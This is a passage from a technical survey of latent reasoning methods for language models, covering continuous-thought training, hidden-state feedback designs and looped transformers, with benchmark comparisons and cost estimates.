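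These results don't necessarily contradict the search that Zhu, Hao and colleagues observed. Their model had only two layers and could not have followed a four-step route in one pass, so it had to use the vectors. GPT-2 has 12 layers, which may be enough to find a short route directly. If so, it would not need to learn a search during training.

More vectors don't necessarily help either. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trained Coconut on school-level word problems with between 6 and 21 vectors. Accuracy was 32.65% with both 6 and 21, and stayed between 31% and 34% in between. The speed-up shrank from 3.14 times with 6 vectors to 1.38 times with 21.

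*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), which examined models of up to 8 billion parameters, found evidence that models do use their latent vectors. The arrangement of the vectors closely resembled that of written solutions, and changing the vectors could steer the reasoning. The steering is stronger evidence, because the resemblance could exist even if the model didn't need the vectors. Whether a model uses its vectors seems to depend on the problem and on how the model was trained.

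A model may also lose what it has worked out. In *Why limit the Residual Stream to Layers and not Tokens?* (ICML 2026), Farhan, Chaudary and colleagues reported that Coconut got 10.4% of HotpotQA answers exactly right, compared with 11.0% for written steps. They argue that each pass overwrites the previous hidden state, and by their measure 87% of the information was gone by the sixth pass. They added a separate memory, with learned gates that control what is stored, read and forgotten. This raised scores by 3.6 points on HotpotQA, 2.6 on GSM8K and 4.0 on ProsQA.

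In Coconut as Hao and colleagues describe it, the earlier vectors stay in the sequence and later passes can attend to them, so "overwrites" is too strong. The loss is more likely a failure to retrieve facts. The 0.6-point gap on HotpotQA is too small to rank the two methods, since Farhan and colleagues trained one 124-million-parameter model once per test. The gains from the memory are larger, but they need repeating for the same reason.

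### Giving the vectors something to learn from

Without the curriculum, Coconut did no better than answering directly. A correct answer gives only indirect feedback on the first of six vectors, and even with the curriculum, no vector has its own training target. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaced the curriculum with self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student.

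As the teacher, the model reads the question and a correct written solution. As the student, it reads only the question and produces six vectors. Both then reach the phrase "The answer is:". At the colon, the teacher's hidden states reflect the whole written solution, and training pulls the student's states at that one position towards them:

loss = (1 / M) × sum over the M layers of |teacher state − student state|

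This term adjusts only the student. Two other terms train the teacher to write solutions and the student to give the answer. Shen and colleagues left out the last step of each solution because it contains the answer, which the teacher could have copied instead of representing the reasoning.

With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K, close to the 44.1% for written steps. With Llama 3.2 1B, it scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written steps and 30.9% for direct answers. It was about 2.7 times as fast as writing short equations and 5.9 times as fast as writing full sentences. A later extension, SIM-CoT, gives each vector its own training signal. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a decoder that learns to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding vector.

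Neither method makes training parallel. To train on a problem with n vectors, Coconut needs n + 1 forward passes one after another, because each vector depends on the one before. Teacher forcing can't help because nobody knows the correct vectors in advance. Six vectors are manageable, but a modern chain of thought has thousands of tokens.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT also generate their vectors one at a time, so they save time only by taking fewer steps. It found that earlier latent methods fell further behind written steps as models grew. Its own design, which repeats layers, closed the gap on GSM8K at 3 billion parameters.

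### When hidden states do not fit the input

Some of that decline may come from a mismatch between the last layer's states, which are suited to scoring the next token, and the token embeddings, which are the only inputs the first layer has ever received. The two can be quite different, particularly in models that use separate matrices for input and output.

Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, therefore mix the hidden state with a soft token:

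next input = α × hidden state + (1 − α) × average of the likely tokens' embeddings

The average always lies among the embeddings that the first layer was trained on. If α is 0.5, the mixture is at most half as far from them as the raw hidden state is.

Their method also keeps most of the written chain. After training on written solutions, the model gets extra latent positions only where its probability for the correct next token was low. These positions receive raw hidden states at first and the mixture in the last stage. The table gives the average over four tests of school-level word problems for Llama models trained on GSM8K.

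| Parameters | Written steps | Coconut | Soft tokens | Latent Thoughts Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29.9% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion | 50.5% | 50.3% | 44.5% | 52.4% |
| 8 billion | 61.7% | 41.5% | 66.0% | 70.3% |

Coconut did worse at 8 billion parameters than at 3 billion. This fits the mismatch explanation, because only the largest of these models has separate input and output matrices. Removing the mixture lowered the score by 8.0 points at 3 billion parameters and by 23.5 at 8 billion, which also fits.

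The comparison with written steps is less convincing. The 1-billion-parameter model scored only 14.9% on GSM8K with written steps, while Shen and colleagues got 61.6% from a Llama model of the same size trained on many more problems. The vectors may have helped here partly because the written chains were so poor.

### Nothing to sample

Reinforcement learning made written chains long and effective, but it is not easy to apply to hidden states. For each token in an attempt, the usual algorithm compares the token's probability under the updated model with its probability when the model wrote it. A hidden state has no such probability, because the model computes it directly instead of sampling it.

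Deterministic vectors, like soft tokens, also produce attempts that are too similar, and adding noise can make them more varied. *LEPO* (2026) found that noisy vectors beat deterministic ones after reinforcement learning, both with one attempt and with 32. But *Beyond Imitation* (2026) argues that such noise makes exploration unconstrained, so good sequences of vectors are hard to find.

*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) avoids the problem by applying the algorithm only to the written tokens. The vectors stay deterministic, and training still rewards attempts that use them.

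### An agent that switches between vectors and words

Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, combined several of these repairs in October 2026. Their HybridAgent can reason in vectors, write text, run Python programs and search the web. It enters latent mode by writing a marker, and it leaves when the embedding closest to its current vector is that of the closing marker. To deal with the mismatch, a small network adjusts each hidden state h before it goes back in:

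next input = h + W₂ σ(W₁ h)

W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Without this network, a version with 14 billion parameters scored 71.4% on MATH-500 instead of 88.2%.

They started with 54,000 written solutions that use tools and marked the easier reasoning steps for conversion into vectors. They chose these steps using language models and a measure of the model's entropy. High-entropy steps, where the model is uncertain, stayed in text. Latent Thoughts Tuning does the opposite, adding vectors where the model is uncertain.

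Training then takes two passes, each processing the text in parallel, however many vectors there are. The first pass reads the original text and computes a vector for every word in the converted steps. The second replaces those words with the vectors, and trains the model to write the remaining text and to keep each vector close to the embedding of the word it replaced. This avoids sequential training and gives every vector a target, although the first pass still computes each vector from correct words instead of earlier vectors. For reinforcement learning, the researchers replay the recorded vectors unchanged and adjust only the probabilities of written tokens. The model learns to make better use of its vectors, but the reward isn't traced back through them.

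They trained Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on 11 benchmarks. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with the best text agent built on the same model. That agent used a reinforcement learning method called ARPO.

| Test | Text agent | HybridAgent |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 37.1% | 39.2% |
| MATH-500 | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 46.5% | 48.0% |
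| GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| WebWalker (finding facts within websites) | 32.0% | 42.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.8% | 14.4% |

The gains in mathematics are smaller than the paper's stated uncertainty of ±3.8 points for those tests. The gains on the last three tests are clearer, with an uncertainty of about ±1.7 points. HybridAgent also beat larger models such as Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6 Luna on WebWalker and GAIA. But on Humanity's Last Exam, Kimi-K3 scored 31.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 29.0%, while the largest HybridAgent scored 16.0%.

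Unlike Coconut on ProsQA, HybridAgent depends heavily on its vectors. When the researchers replaced them with vectors from another problem, the largest version's MATH-500 score fell from 88.2% to 48.6%. Reordering the original vectors within each block lowered it to 76.4%. But replacing each vector with the embedding of its nearest token lowered it only to 87.2%. Although a vector can carry more information than a token, almost everything useful in these vectors therefore fitted into one ordinary token each, as one would expect from training that pulls each vector towards a word.

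HybridAgent's efficiency is more impressive. It took 35.5% to 54.7% fewer steps than matching text agents and ran 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast. Zou, Qi and colleagues estimate the cost of a million questions as follows.

| Parameters | Text agent | HybridAgent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | $359 | $98 | 3.7 times |
| 8 billion | $439 | $121 | 3.6 times |
| 14 billion | $470 | $176 | 2.7 times |

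The estimate assumes an H100 graphics processor that costs $2.50 per hour and runs at 10% of its peak speed. It leaves out reading the prompt, attention over earlier text and tool use, so a real bill would be higher and the ratio might differ.

A latent step takes a full forward pass, just like a written one, so the saving comes almost entirely from taking fewer steps. It's unclear how much of that saving requires vectors, because the comparison doesn't include a text agent trained to be brief. Li, Zhong and colleagues got similar savings from written chains without losing accuracy.

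## Feeding hidden states back alongside the words

Coconut writes no tokens while it reasons in vectors, so ordinary text can't provide a training target for each step. A model can instead keep choosing a token at every step and pass both that token and a hidden state to the next position. Every position still has a correct next token to train on, and the output is still text. Researchers call this extra input latent feedback.

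### The Feedback Transformer

Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, let even the first layer read finished results from earlier positions. In their Feedback Transformer, attention in every layer reads the same memory vector for each earlier position:

memory(t) = sum over layers l of w(l) × state(t, l)

Training sets the weights w(l), which add up to one. The first layer at one position can therefore use what the last layer computed at the previous position.

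One test of the Feedback Transformer required models to give the values of variables after a program of 100 short statements, such as "add one to y if x is 4". With three variables, a standard transformer got 33.7% right with four layers and 47.4% with eight, while the Feedback Transformer got 99.1%. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, got 82.8%. With five variables, the LSTM fell to 32.1% because it has to keep all the values in a single vector. The Feedback Transformer, which keeps a vector for every position, still got 92.6%.

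The gain was smaller on ordinary text. On Wikipedia articles, a Feedback Transformer with 126 million parameters reached a perplexity of 18.3, compared with 19.9 for a standard transformer with 140 million. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better.

The model could not be trained on all positions in parallel, because each position needed the finished memory of the one before. Training took 3.5 days instead of 1.2, even though all the layers shared one set of keys and values to save time. The slowdown is tolerable for a small model but a serious obstacle for one trained on trillions of tokens.

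### One hidden state, one token

In August 2026, Wang, Cai and colleagues published a design that keeps most of the parallel training. Their Full-bandwidth Transformer combines the previous position's top hidden state h with the embedding e of the chosen token:

next input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore controls how much of each entry of W_H h reaches the next input. If W_H h is (4, −2) and the token's half of the formula gives (0.9, 0.1), the next input is (3.6, −0.2).

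Wang and colleagues chose this lopsided formula because they feared that a model would learn to ignore the hidden state if the two were simply added. But a sum worked just as well in a smaller test.

The model processes the prompt in the usual way. When generating text, it combines each chosen token's embedding with the hidden state that produced the token, and sends the result through all the layers. The KV cache works as before. On one H100 GPU, generation slowed from 214 to 209 tokens per second.

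In the earlier example, a three-layer model followed a table from row 17 to row 731 but couldn't continue from there if it wrote "so" instead of the number. With latent feedback, it could write "so" and still continue, because the hidden state carries the number back to layer 1.

Wang and colleagues checked that such information reaches the next input. They wrote short programs that all ended in a colon, where the correct continuation depended on a value set near the start. In a standard transformer, the input at the colon is always the same embedding, so it contains nothing about that value. When they added the previous position's hidden state to that embedding, a simple classifier could read the value from the input in at least 99.6% of cases. They caution that the model may not use this information, even though a classifier can read it.

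### Training in a few parallel passes

The model has to learn to use hidden states in its input, but each hidden state depends on the one before it, as in the Feedback Transformer. Wang and colleagues approximate these states by running the whole text through the model several times.

The first pass is an ordinary one. For the second, they shift all the top hidden states one position to the right, combine them with the embeddings, and run all positions in parallel again. In "the cat sat", the second pass at "sat" receives the state that the first pass produced at "cat". In a third pass, it receives the state from the second pass at "cat", which already includes feedback from "the". The training loss is

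loss = loss of the first pass + average loss of the later passes

*The Temporal Residual* (2026), which adds latent feedback to models that have already been trained, describes this method as a Jacobi iteration. Repeated passes bring the hidden states toward those that token-by-token generation would compute. These are a fixed point, meaning another pass would not change them. After k passes, the hidden states for the first k tokens are exact, so a text of 1,000 tokens could need 1,000 passes. In practice, the hidden states nearly stop changing after about three passes.

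The model's loss stays stable over extra passes only if training prepares the model for them. Wang and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, using one pass for the first 75% of training and two passes for the rest. The model did well with two passes, but its loss became unstable with more. They then replaced some of the two-pass training, 3% of the total, with three-pass training. The loss stayed flat through 30 passes, and in a further test it was still stable after 1,000.

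Wang and colleagues don't know exactly why so little was enough. One likely reason is that in two-pass training, the model receives only hidden states from an ordinary pass without feedback. During generation, it receives states that were themselves computed with feedback, and training doesn't include these until the third pass.

The 3% schedule does not work for every training run. When the same schedule was used to train on 400 billion tokens, the model again became unstable beyond the trained number of passes. Using three passes for the whole last quarter of training fixed this, as did using four passes in the final 3%. *The Temporal Residual* reports that models trained with few passes also do well at that number but get worse as more passes bring them closer to the fixed point. It therefore trains with six passes, and traces errors back through only the last two to limit computation.

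The average number of passes under the 3% schedule is

0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28

so training takes about 28% more computation than usual. With three passes for the last quarter, it takes 50% more. The measured times agree closely: a training step took 0.36 seconds with one pass, 0.75 with two and 1.13 with three, which works out at 30% and 53% more time overall.

Feedback also makes it harder to reuse finished text. A standard model can rebuild its KV cache from the tokens in one parallel pass, but with feedback the cache also depends on the hidden states that were fed back. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning when computing how probable an old attempt is under the updated model. On four answers averaging 420 tokens, three passes rebuilt the cache to within about 1.2% and gave the same most likely token at 99.88% of positions. This is encouraging, but Wang and colleagues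 did not train a model with reinforcement learning.

### Results with one billion parameters

The table compares models after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The Full-bandwidth Transformer is the version that used three passes for the last quarter of its 400 billion tokens. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests on which a model gets three attempts.

| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice |
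|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 70.1% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 73.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 47.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% |
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 50.0% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| MBPP | 40.3% | 41.9% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% |
| Average | 50.0% | 52.4% | 49.9% | 51.9% | 53.3% |

With feedback off, the model did about as well as a standard one trained on the same number of tokens. The improvement therefore comes from using feedback, not from the extra training passes themselves. Reading the prompt twice means running a second pass over it with feedback before generation starts, which doubles the compute needed to process the prompt.

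Results on individual benchmarks are uncertain. A score near 47% on the 500 problems in MATH-500 has a standard error of about 2.2 points, almost as large as the gain from feedback. Before instruction tuning, feedback did not consistently improve scores on that test. Even after tuning, it made little difference to following detailed instructions or to creative writing.

Wang and colleagues report that models trained with feedback match or approach standard transformers trained on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. The extra passes multiply training computation by 1.28 to 1.5, so by this measure feedback saves more training text than computation.

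A model that can carry results in its hidden state should need fewer words, and feeding hidden states back sometimes had this effect. When asked for the last nonzero digit of 137/500, the base model without feedback did long division for hundreds of tokens. With feedback, it wrote 137/500 = 0.274 almost immediately. Answers to MATH-500 problems were also generally shorter with feedback, as long as the prompt contained no worked examples.

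The effect weakened when the prompt contained examples. It also weakened after instruction tuning, when the 137/500 example was no longer shortened. Wang and colleagues suspect the training data is responsible, because its worked solutions came from ordinary reasoning, and a model that imitates them learns to write everything out even when it doesn't need to. If so, training on the model's own attempts might keep the answers short, but nobody has tested this on their models.

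### Which layer to feed back

The top hidden state may be a poor choice to feed back, because it is mainly used to predict the next token, which the next position receives anyway. *T^2MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the state from a later middle layer and feeds it into an earlier middle layer at the next position.

They trained versions of a 30-layer model with 135 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. Across seven tests, the standard model averaged 42.8%. Feeding the last layer back to the first gave 43.4%, and feeding layer 18 back to layer 13 gave 44.1%. They also added feedback to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it briefly on mathematics. It scored 39.9% on GSM8K, compared with 35.8% for the same model trained without feedback.

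Training took two to four times as long because Cai and colleagues usually ran 16 rounds through the middle layers. They acknowledge that a standard transformer given the same training time can outperform theirs.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (December 2026) compared layers by feeding back one hidden state at a time and keeping everything else the same. In both models they tested, a layer somewhat below the top worked best, and the lowest layers were clearly worse.

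Their own design, Attention Latent Feedback, avoids having to choose. It treats the attention part and the feed-forward part of each layer as separate sublayers. Each sublayer l receives

input(l) = (1 − ρ) × usual input + ρ × sum over i ≥ l of β(i) × M(i) v(i)

Here v(i) is the output of sublayer i at the previous position, and the learned matrix M(i) adapts it for reuse. The weights β(i) add up to one and depend on the outputs. The share ρ starts at 1%, and training adjusts it separately for each sublayer. In a model with 16 sublayers, the fifth reads only outputs 5 to 16, because ordinary attention already gives it access to the lower ones. The model also adds a version of the previous top state to the token's embedding.

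Xiong and colleagues trained models of three sizes with two passes in the last quarter and measured their loss on new text in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms.

| Parameters (active per token) | Standard | Full-bandwidth | Attention Latent Feedback | Reduction from standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion (61 million) | 2.0577 | 2.0447 | 2.0333 | 0.024 |
| 2.6 billion (102 million) | 1.9400 | 1.9261 | 1.9170 | 0.023 |
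| 4.0 billion (162 million) | 1.8456 | 1.8322 | 1.8238 | 0.022 |

A reduction of 0.024 nats is like raising the probability of the correct token from 50% to 51.2%. The largest model's average score on seventeen tests of knowledge, reading, common sense and mathematics rose from 45.1% to 47.0%, while the Full-bandwidth version scored 46.3%. That version used two passes instead of the three that Wang and colleagues recommend, so the comparison may understate how well their design can perform.

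Most of the useful information came from nearby layers. Each sublayer gave most of its weight to the outputs at its own depth and the next three above. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the learned weights with a plain average of those four, the models kept 89% to 94% of the gain. For predicting ordinary text, returning results all the way to the first layer, as a written token does, seems to matter less than giving each layer outputs from slightly higher layers.

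For the same training computation, the feedback designs perform about as well as a standard model trained for longer. The two-pass schedule takes about 25% more computation. When Xiong and colleagues instead trained the smallest standard model on 25% more tokens, its loss fell to 2.0395, which is lower than the Full-bandwidth version's but higher than Attention Latent Feedback's. If developers can also make the model larger, they can get a comparable improvement from the same computation without feedback.

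### Other designs from 2026

Xiong and colleagues compare their method with several related ones. ByteDance's Recycler is close to the Full-bandwidth Transformer but adds the hidden state to the embedding, while P2N connects two middle layers. *Turbo Connection* (2026) uses several connections, each with its own learned projection. It links each token to the next because feeding a token's upper layers back into its own lower layers would require running those layers again before every word. The Latent Recurrent Transformer, by Huang, He and colleagues, gives every layer a memory taken from one chosen depth.

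| Design | What it reads | Where the information goes |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback Transformer | weighted sum of all layers, at all earlier positions | attention in every layer |
| Full-bandwidth Transformer | top state at the previous position | first layer, filtered by the token |
| Recycler | top state at the previous position | first layer, added to the token |
| T^2MLR | one later middle layer | one earlier middle layer |
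| P2N | end of a chosen range of layers | start of the same range |
| Turbo Connection | several higher layers | several lower layers |
| Latent Recurrent Transformer | one chosen layer | every layer |
| Attention Latent Feedback | all outputs at the same depth or higher | every sublayer, plus the top state at the input |

All of these except the Feedback Transformer read only the previous position. Nobody has compared them all at a large scale, and Wang and colleagues see no reason to expect a clear winner.

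### How much the bottleneck costs these models

The best estimate of feedback's effect comes from switching it on during generation while the model reads the prompt only once, because this keeps the number of passes the same and changes only the information carried between them. For the Full-bandwidth Transformer in the table of test scores, feedback during generation raised the average by 2.0 points.

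Xiong and colleagues found an even smaller gain. On thirteen tests where their largest model generated a short answer, the standard version got 37.5% right and the version with Attention Latent Feedback got 38.0%. When the feedback version read the prompt twice, it reached 39.7%, so about three quarters of the gain depended on the second reading. That part of the gain is weak evidence about the token bottleneck, because the model doesn't choose any tokens while it reads a prompt, and a second pass gives it twice as many layers in sequence. The scores on the seventeen tests have the same problem, because the models with feedback made three passes over each text and the standard model made only one.

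Two points is a small gain compared with the 39 points that written steps added for the largest PaLM on GSM8K, or with the gains on artificial tasks, where feedback raised accuracy from 34% to 99%. The difference makes sense if the bottleneck matters mainly when a model has to keep track of something it doesn't write down. The programs in Fan and colleagues' test require this at every statement. A worked solution to a school problem already contains the intermediate results as text, and the models learned from such solutions.

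The limit could matter more for larger models, which have more layers whose results can't return to the start. Cai and colleagues report that relative gains on reasoning tests grew with model size, up to one billion parameters, but Xiong and colleagues found that the reduction in loss shrank slightly as their models grew. The answers were also short, at most 32 tokens in the thirteen generation tests and typically a few hundred in the mathematics tests of Wang and colleagues. A leading model writes thousands of tokens on a hard problem and has learned through reinforcement learning how to use them. Feeding hidden states back might save such a model many steps, or it might add little because the model has already learned to write down what it needs.

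## Repeating layers before each word

A model can also do more work in each step by running some of its layers several times before it chooses a token. Researchers call this design a looped transformer, and the technique recurrent depth. The hidden state from the last repeated layer goes back into the first, and every pass uses the same weights, so the model gains serial depth without more parameters. Unlike latent feedback, this doesn't widen the channel between steps, because the model still chooses one token after the last pass, and only that token reaches the first layer at the next position.

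If the three-layer model that gets from row 17 to row 731 runs its layers twice, the second pass starts with row 731, so the model can do three more lookups before it writes anything. If it then writes "so", the layers at the next position can read some of the rows it went through, but none can read the row it ended on.

An extra pass through all the layers takes about as much arithmetic as writing another token and can add as much depth, but it produces no new word for later steps to use. Unlike in Coconut and the Feedback Transformer, training stays parallel. Each pass can process every position of a known text at once because it never depends on the result of a later pass at an earlier position.

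### Running 22 layers twice

Nanbeige4.2-3B is a small model for programming and tool use from the Chinese company Boss Zhipin. Raschka uses it as the simplest example of looping. Each token goes through 22 layers, and the result goes through the same layers again. According to the developers' report, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the model has 4 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them outside the embeddings. The table compares it with two imaginary models that have the same kind of layers but no loop.

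| | 22 layers, run once | 22 layers, run twice | 44 different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the layers | 3 billion | 3 billion | 6 billion |
| Operations per token, without attention to earlier text | 6 billion | 12 billion | 12 billion |
| Longest dependent chain per token | 22 layers | 44 layers | 44 layers |
| Cache per token | 88 KiB | 176 KiB | 176 KiB |

The cache figures use the eight key and value heads of 128 numbers each that *Agentic AI at Two Different Scales* lists for the model. With keys and values for 44 layer applications, a token adds

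2 × 44 × 8 × 128 = 90,112 numbers

at two bytes each. The second pass needs its own entries because the hidden states that enter a layer are different the second time. Looping therefore saves memory only on the weights, about 6 GB compared with 44 different layers. At 100,000 tokens the cache takes 18 GB, and half of that belongs to the second pass.

Boss Zhipin's researchers also tried sharing one cache between both passes. This halved the cache, but the model gained less from looping, so they kept the caches separate. The extra memory is an obstacle on small machines. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, ran the model on a computer with 32 GiB of memory, where it could process a prompt of 4,096 tokens but not one of 8,192. Processing the prompt 256 tokens at a time raised the limit to 11,231. Halloran says the loop doubles the memory that attention needs, though processing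 the prompt in pieces would also help a model without a loop.

The developers chose two passes mainly to limit computation. In an online discussion, *Undocumented config params + two questions on loop depth and length-control RL*, they said they had trained small models from scratch with one, two and three passes. Three passes did better than two, but the gain was much smaller than from one to two, and the training loss jumped more often.

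The finished model scores far higher than its predecessor, Nanbeige4-3B, which has the same number of parameters. Before any fine-tuning, the score on GSM8K rose from 85.9% to 92.7%, and the score on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge across many subjects, rose from 47.6% to 63.8%. The developers had also improved the training data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the loop.

### From the Universal Transformer to GLM-5.4

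The idea dates from the Universal Transformer of 2018, which applied a single layer repeatedly. In one version, the number of passes could differ from token to token. After each pass, a small trained function gives a probability of stopping, and the model stops processing that token once the sum of these probabilities exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the token gets three passes.

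Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger looped model, with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. As Raschka describes it, the model has two ordinary layers, then four repeated layers, then two more ordinary ones. Every pass through the repeated layers receives the output of the first two layers, so the original input doesn't fade. The number of passes varied at random during training, so a user can later choose 8, 32 or 64. The model can also stop when two successive passes give nearly the same probabilities for the next token.

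Mixture-of-Recursions, also from 2025, uses a small network called a router to decide how many passes each token gets. One version decides at the start, and another chooses before each pass which tokens continue. This could save a lot of computation, since many tokens in a chain of thought are almost certain before the model writes them. In the comparisons that Raschka reproduces, an ordinary transformer did best at the smallest size, 135 million parameters. At larger sizes, Mixture-of-Recursions often did better for the same training computation, but with the largest amount of training computation several of the results were nearly equal.

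ByteDance's Ouro followed in October 2025 and repeats its whole stack up to four times. It too learns when to stop, although the released code always runs all four passes. To count how many layers a token goes through in such models, Raschka, in *looped depth sharing*, uses

layer applications = layers before the loop + repeated layers × passes + layers after the loop

| Model | Before | Repeated | Passes | After | Layer applications |
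|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues' model, set to 32 passes | 2 | 4 | 32 | 2 | 132 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 0 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0 | 22 | 2 | 0 | 44 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 6 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 48 |
| GLM-5.4 | 26 | 28 | 2 | 24 | 106 |

The last two came out within three days of each other in November 2026. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, is small enough to run on a laptop. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 750 billion parameters and is the company's flagship and first looped model. Z.ai says it matches models of two to three trillion parameters, but Maier (2026) points out in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that the announcement contained no benchmark scores for it.

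Ouro's cache takes 1.5 MiB per token. Its developers cut this to a quarter, with little loss of accuracy, by keeping only the entries from the last pass while generating text. This probably also lets more information pass between steps. If the first pass at a new token reads entries from the fourth pass at earlier tokens, those entries come from states that have already been through at least 144 layer applications. Results could then reach shallower layers without the model writing them out, as they do with latent feedback.

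### What passes can replace in theory

Looping suits problems that need the same operation many times. If one pass can do one lookup in a table, 500 passes with the same weights can do 500. Saunshi and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that a looped transformer can reproduce a chain of thought of T steps in T passes. They also trained models on artificial tasks such as addition and following a chain of references. Models that ran a few layers many times did nearly as well as equally deep models with no repeated layers, and much better than models that ran the few layers only once.

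Those tasks favour looped models. Saunshi and colleagues found that looped models predict ordinary text less well than standard models that use the same computation, according to *SMELT* (2026), a study of looping from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and two other organisations. But the looped models did better on reasoning tasks than their performance on ordinary text would suggest.

When a problem can be solved in a few parallel rounds, a looped model may need far fewer passes than a chain of thought needs tokens. For example, it can compose a list of permutations by combining neighbouring pairs in each pass, using the same weights every time. Each pass halves the list, so a million permutations take 20 passes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can recognise any regular language, which includes this task, and can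 decide whether a route connects two points in a network.

A written chain of about log n tokens cannot do this if the model calculates with fixed-point numbers and TC0 is smaller than NC1. The comparison favours loops because a pass updates all positions of the text, while a written token adds one symbol at the end. Merrill and Sabharwal also worked out what loops and filler tokens can do together:

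(log n)^d passes with polynomially many filler tokens solve exactly the problems in TC^d

If d is zero, the number of passes is fixed, and the class is TC0. Nanbeige4.2-3B always makes two passes, so without written steps it is limited to TC0, like any other transformer of fixed depth. Problems with no known shortcut, such as repeated squaring, would need about as many passes as a chain of thought needs steps, but the number of written steps doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

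### Better reasoning, but no more knowledge

Geiping and colleagues' model hardly improved on HellaSwag, the text-completion test, after about eight passes, but more passes raised its scores on GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. Similarly, written steps help most with calculation and least where there is no intermediate result to work out.

Extra passes don't seem to give a model more facts. Raschka describes a June 2025 experiment, *Beyond Parameters*, that measured memorisation and reasoning separately. With the number of parameters held constant, repeating layers left the amount of stored information almost unchanged but improved results on multi-step mathematics problems. A model stores facts in its weights, and a second pass uses the same weights. The second pass could still help the model combine facts, because after finding the first fact in a high layer, it gets another chance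 to look up the second in a lower one.

A newer model separates these effects more clearly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a research version, released alongside Inkling 2 Mini, that can run with different numbers of passes. More passes improved its scores on tests with very long prompts, but not on four tests of factual knowledge, including SimpleQA Verified.

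The company also measured this version's time horizon when it writes no reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure. Researchers estimate how long people with a calculator, pencil and paper need for each question, then find the length at which the model's success rate is 50%. The Thinking Machines model's time horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a test of serial reasoning, the model kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as it had used in training.

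So tripling the passes somewhat more than doubled the length of the problems the model could solve without writing out its steps, but these were still problems that take a person less than a minute. The model has to write out its steps to solve anything much longer.

### Looping at equal cost

Most studies compare a looped model with a standard one that has the same number of parameters but does less computation, which gives the looped model an unfair advantage. The review *Looped Transformers* (2026) does not rank the designs because their experiments differ so much, and reports each result with its baseline and the resources used.

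When the computation is equal, looping has a cost of its own. *SMELT* cites Schwethelm and colleagues, who held the computation per token constant in ordinary dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. They found that r passes through a block of layers are worth about

r^0.46 different blocks

Two passes through the same block are therefore worth 1.38 different blocks, and four passes are worth 1.89. Since two passes take as much computation as two different blocks, a dense looped model performs worse than an unlooped one that uses the same computation.

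*SMELT* got a different result with mixture-of-experts models. In these, each layer contains many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Adding experts adds little computation, so a developer can use them to replace the parameters that a looped model would otherwise lose. For one 12-layer model, the researchers ran the middle six layers twice, for 18 layer applications. To offset the extra computation, they narrowed the hidden state from 1,280 numbers to 1,056. They then raised the number of experts in each layer from 192 to 288 to restore the lost parameters. The computation per token, total parameters and cache size all stayed within about 4% of the standard model's.

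Two passes worked best under these conditions. In a test at the same depth, the loss on new text was 1.9445 without a loop, 1.9257 with two passes, 1.9385 with three and 1.9360 with four. The loss was higher with three or four passes than with two because each extra pass forced the researchers to make the model narrower. Repeating the middle half of the layers also worked better than repeating all of them.

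They then trained pairs of models at four sizes, with up to 54 billion parameters outside the embeddings, and fitted a curve that predicts loss from computation for each design. From the curves they calculated

saving = 1 − computation of the looped model / computation of the standard model at the same loss

The table gives the savings, with 95% intervals in brackets, for models that leave different shares of their parameters unused for each token.

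| Training computation | 85% unused | 95% unused | 97% unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ operations | 10.0% (1–22) | 7.8% (3–15) | 6.8% (4–14) |
| 10²¹ operations | 18.0% (8–28) | 15.8% (10–25) | 14.7% (8–25) |

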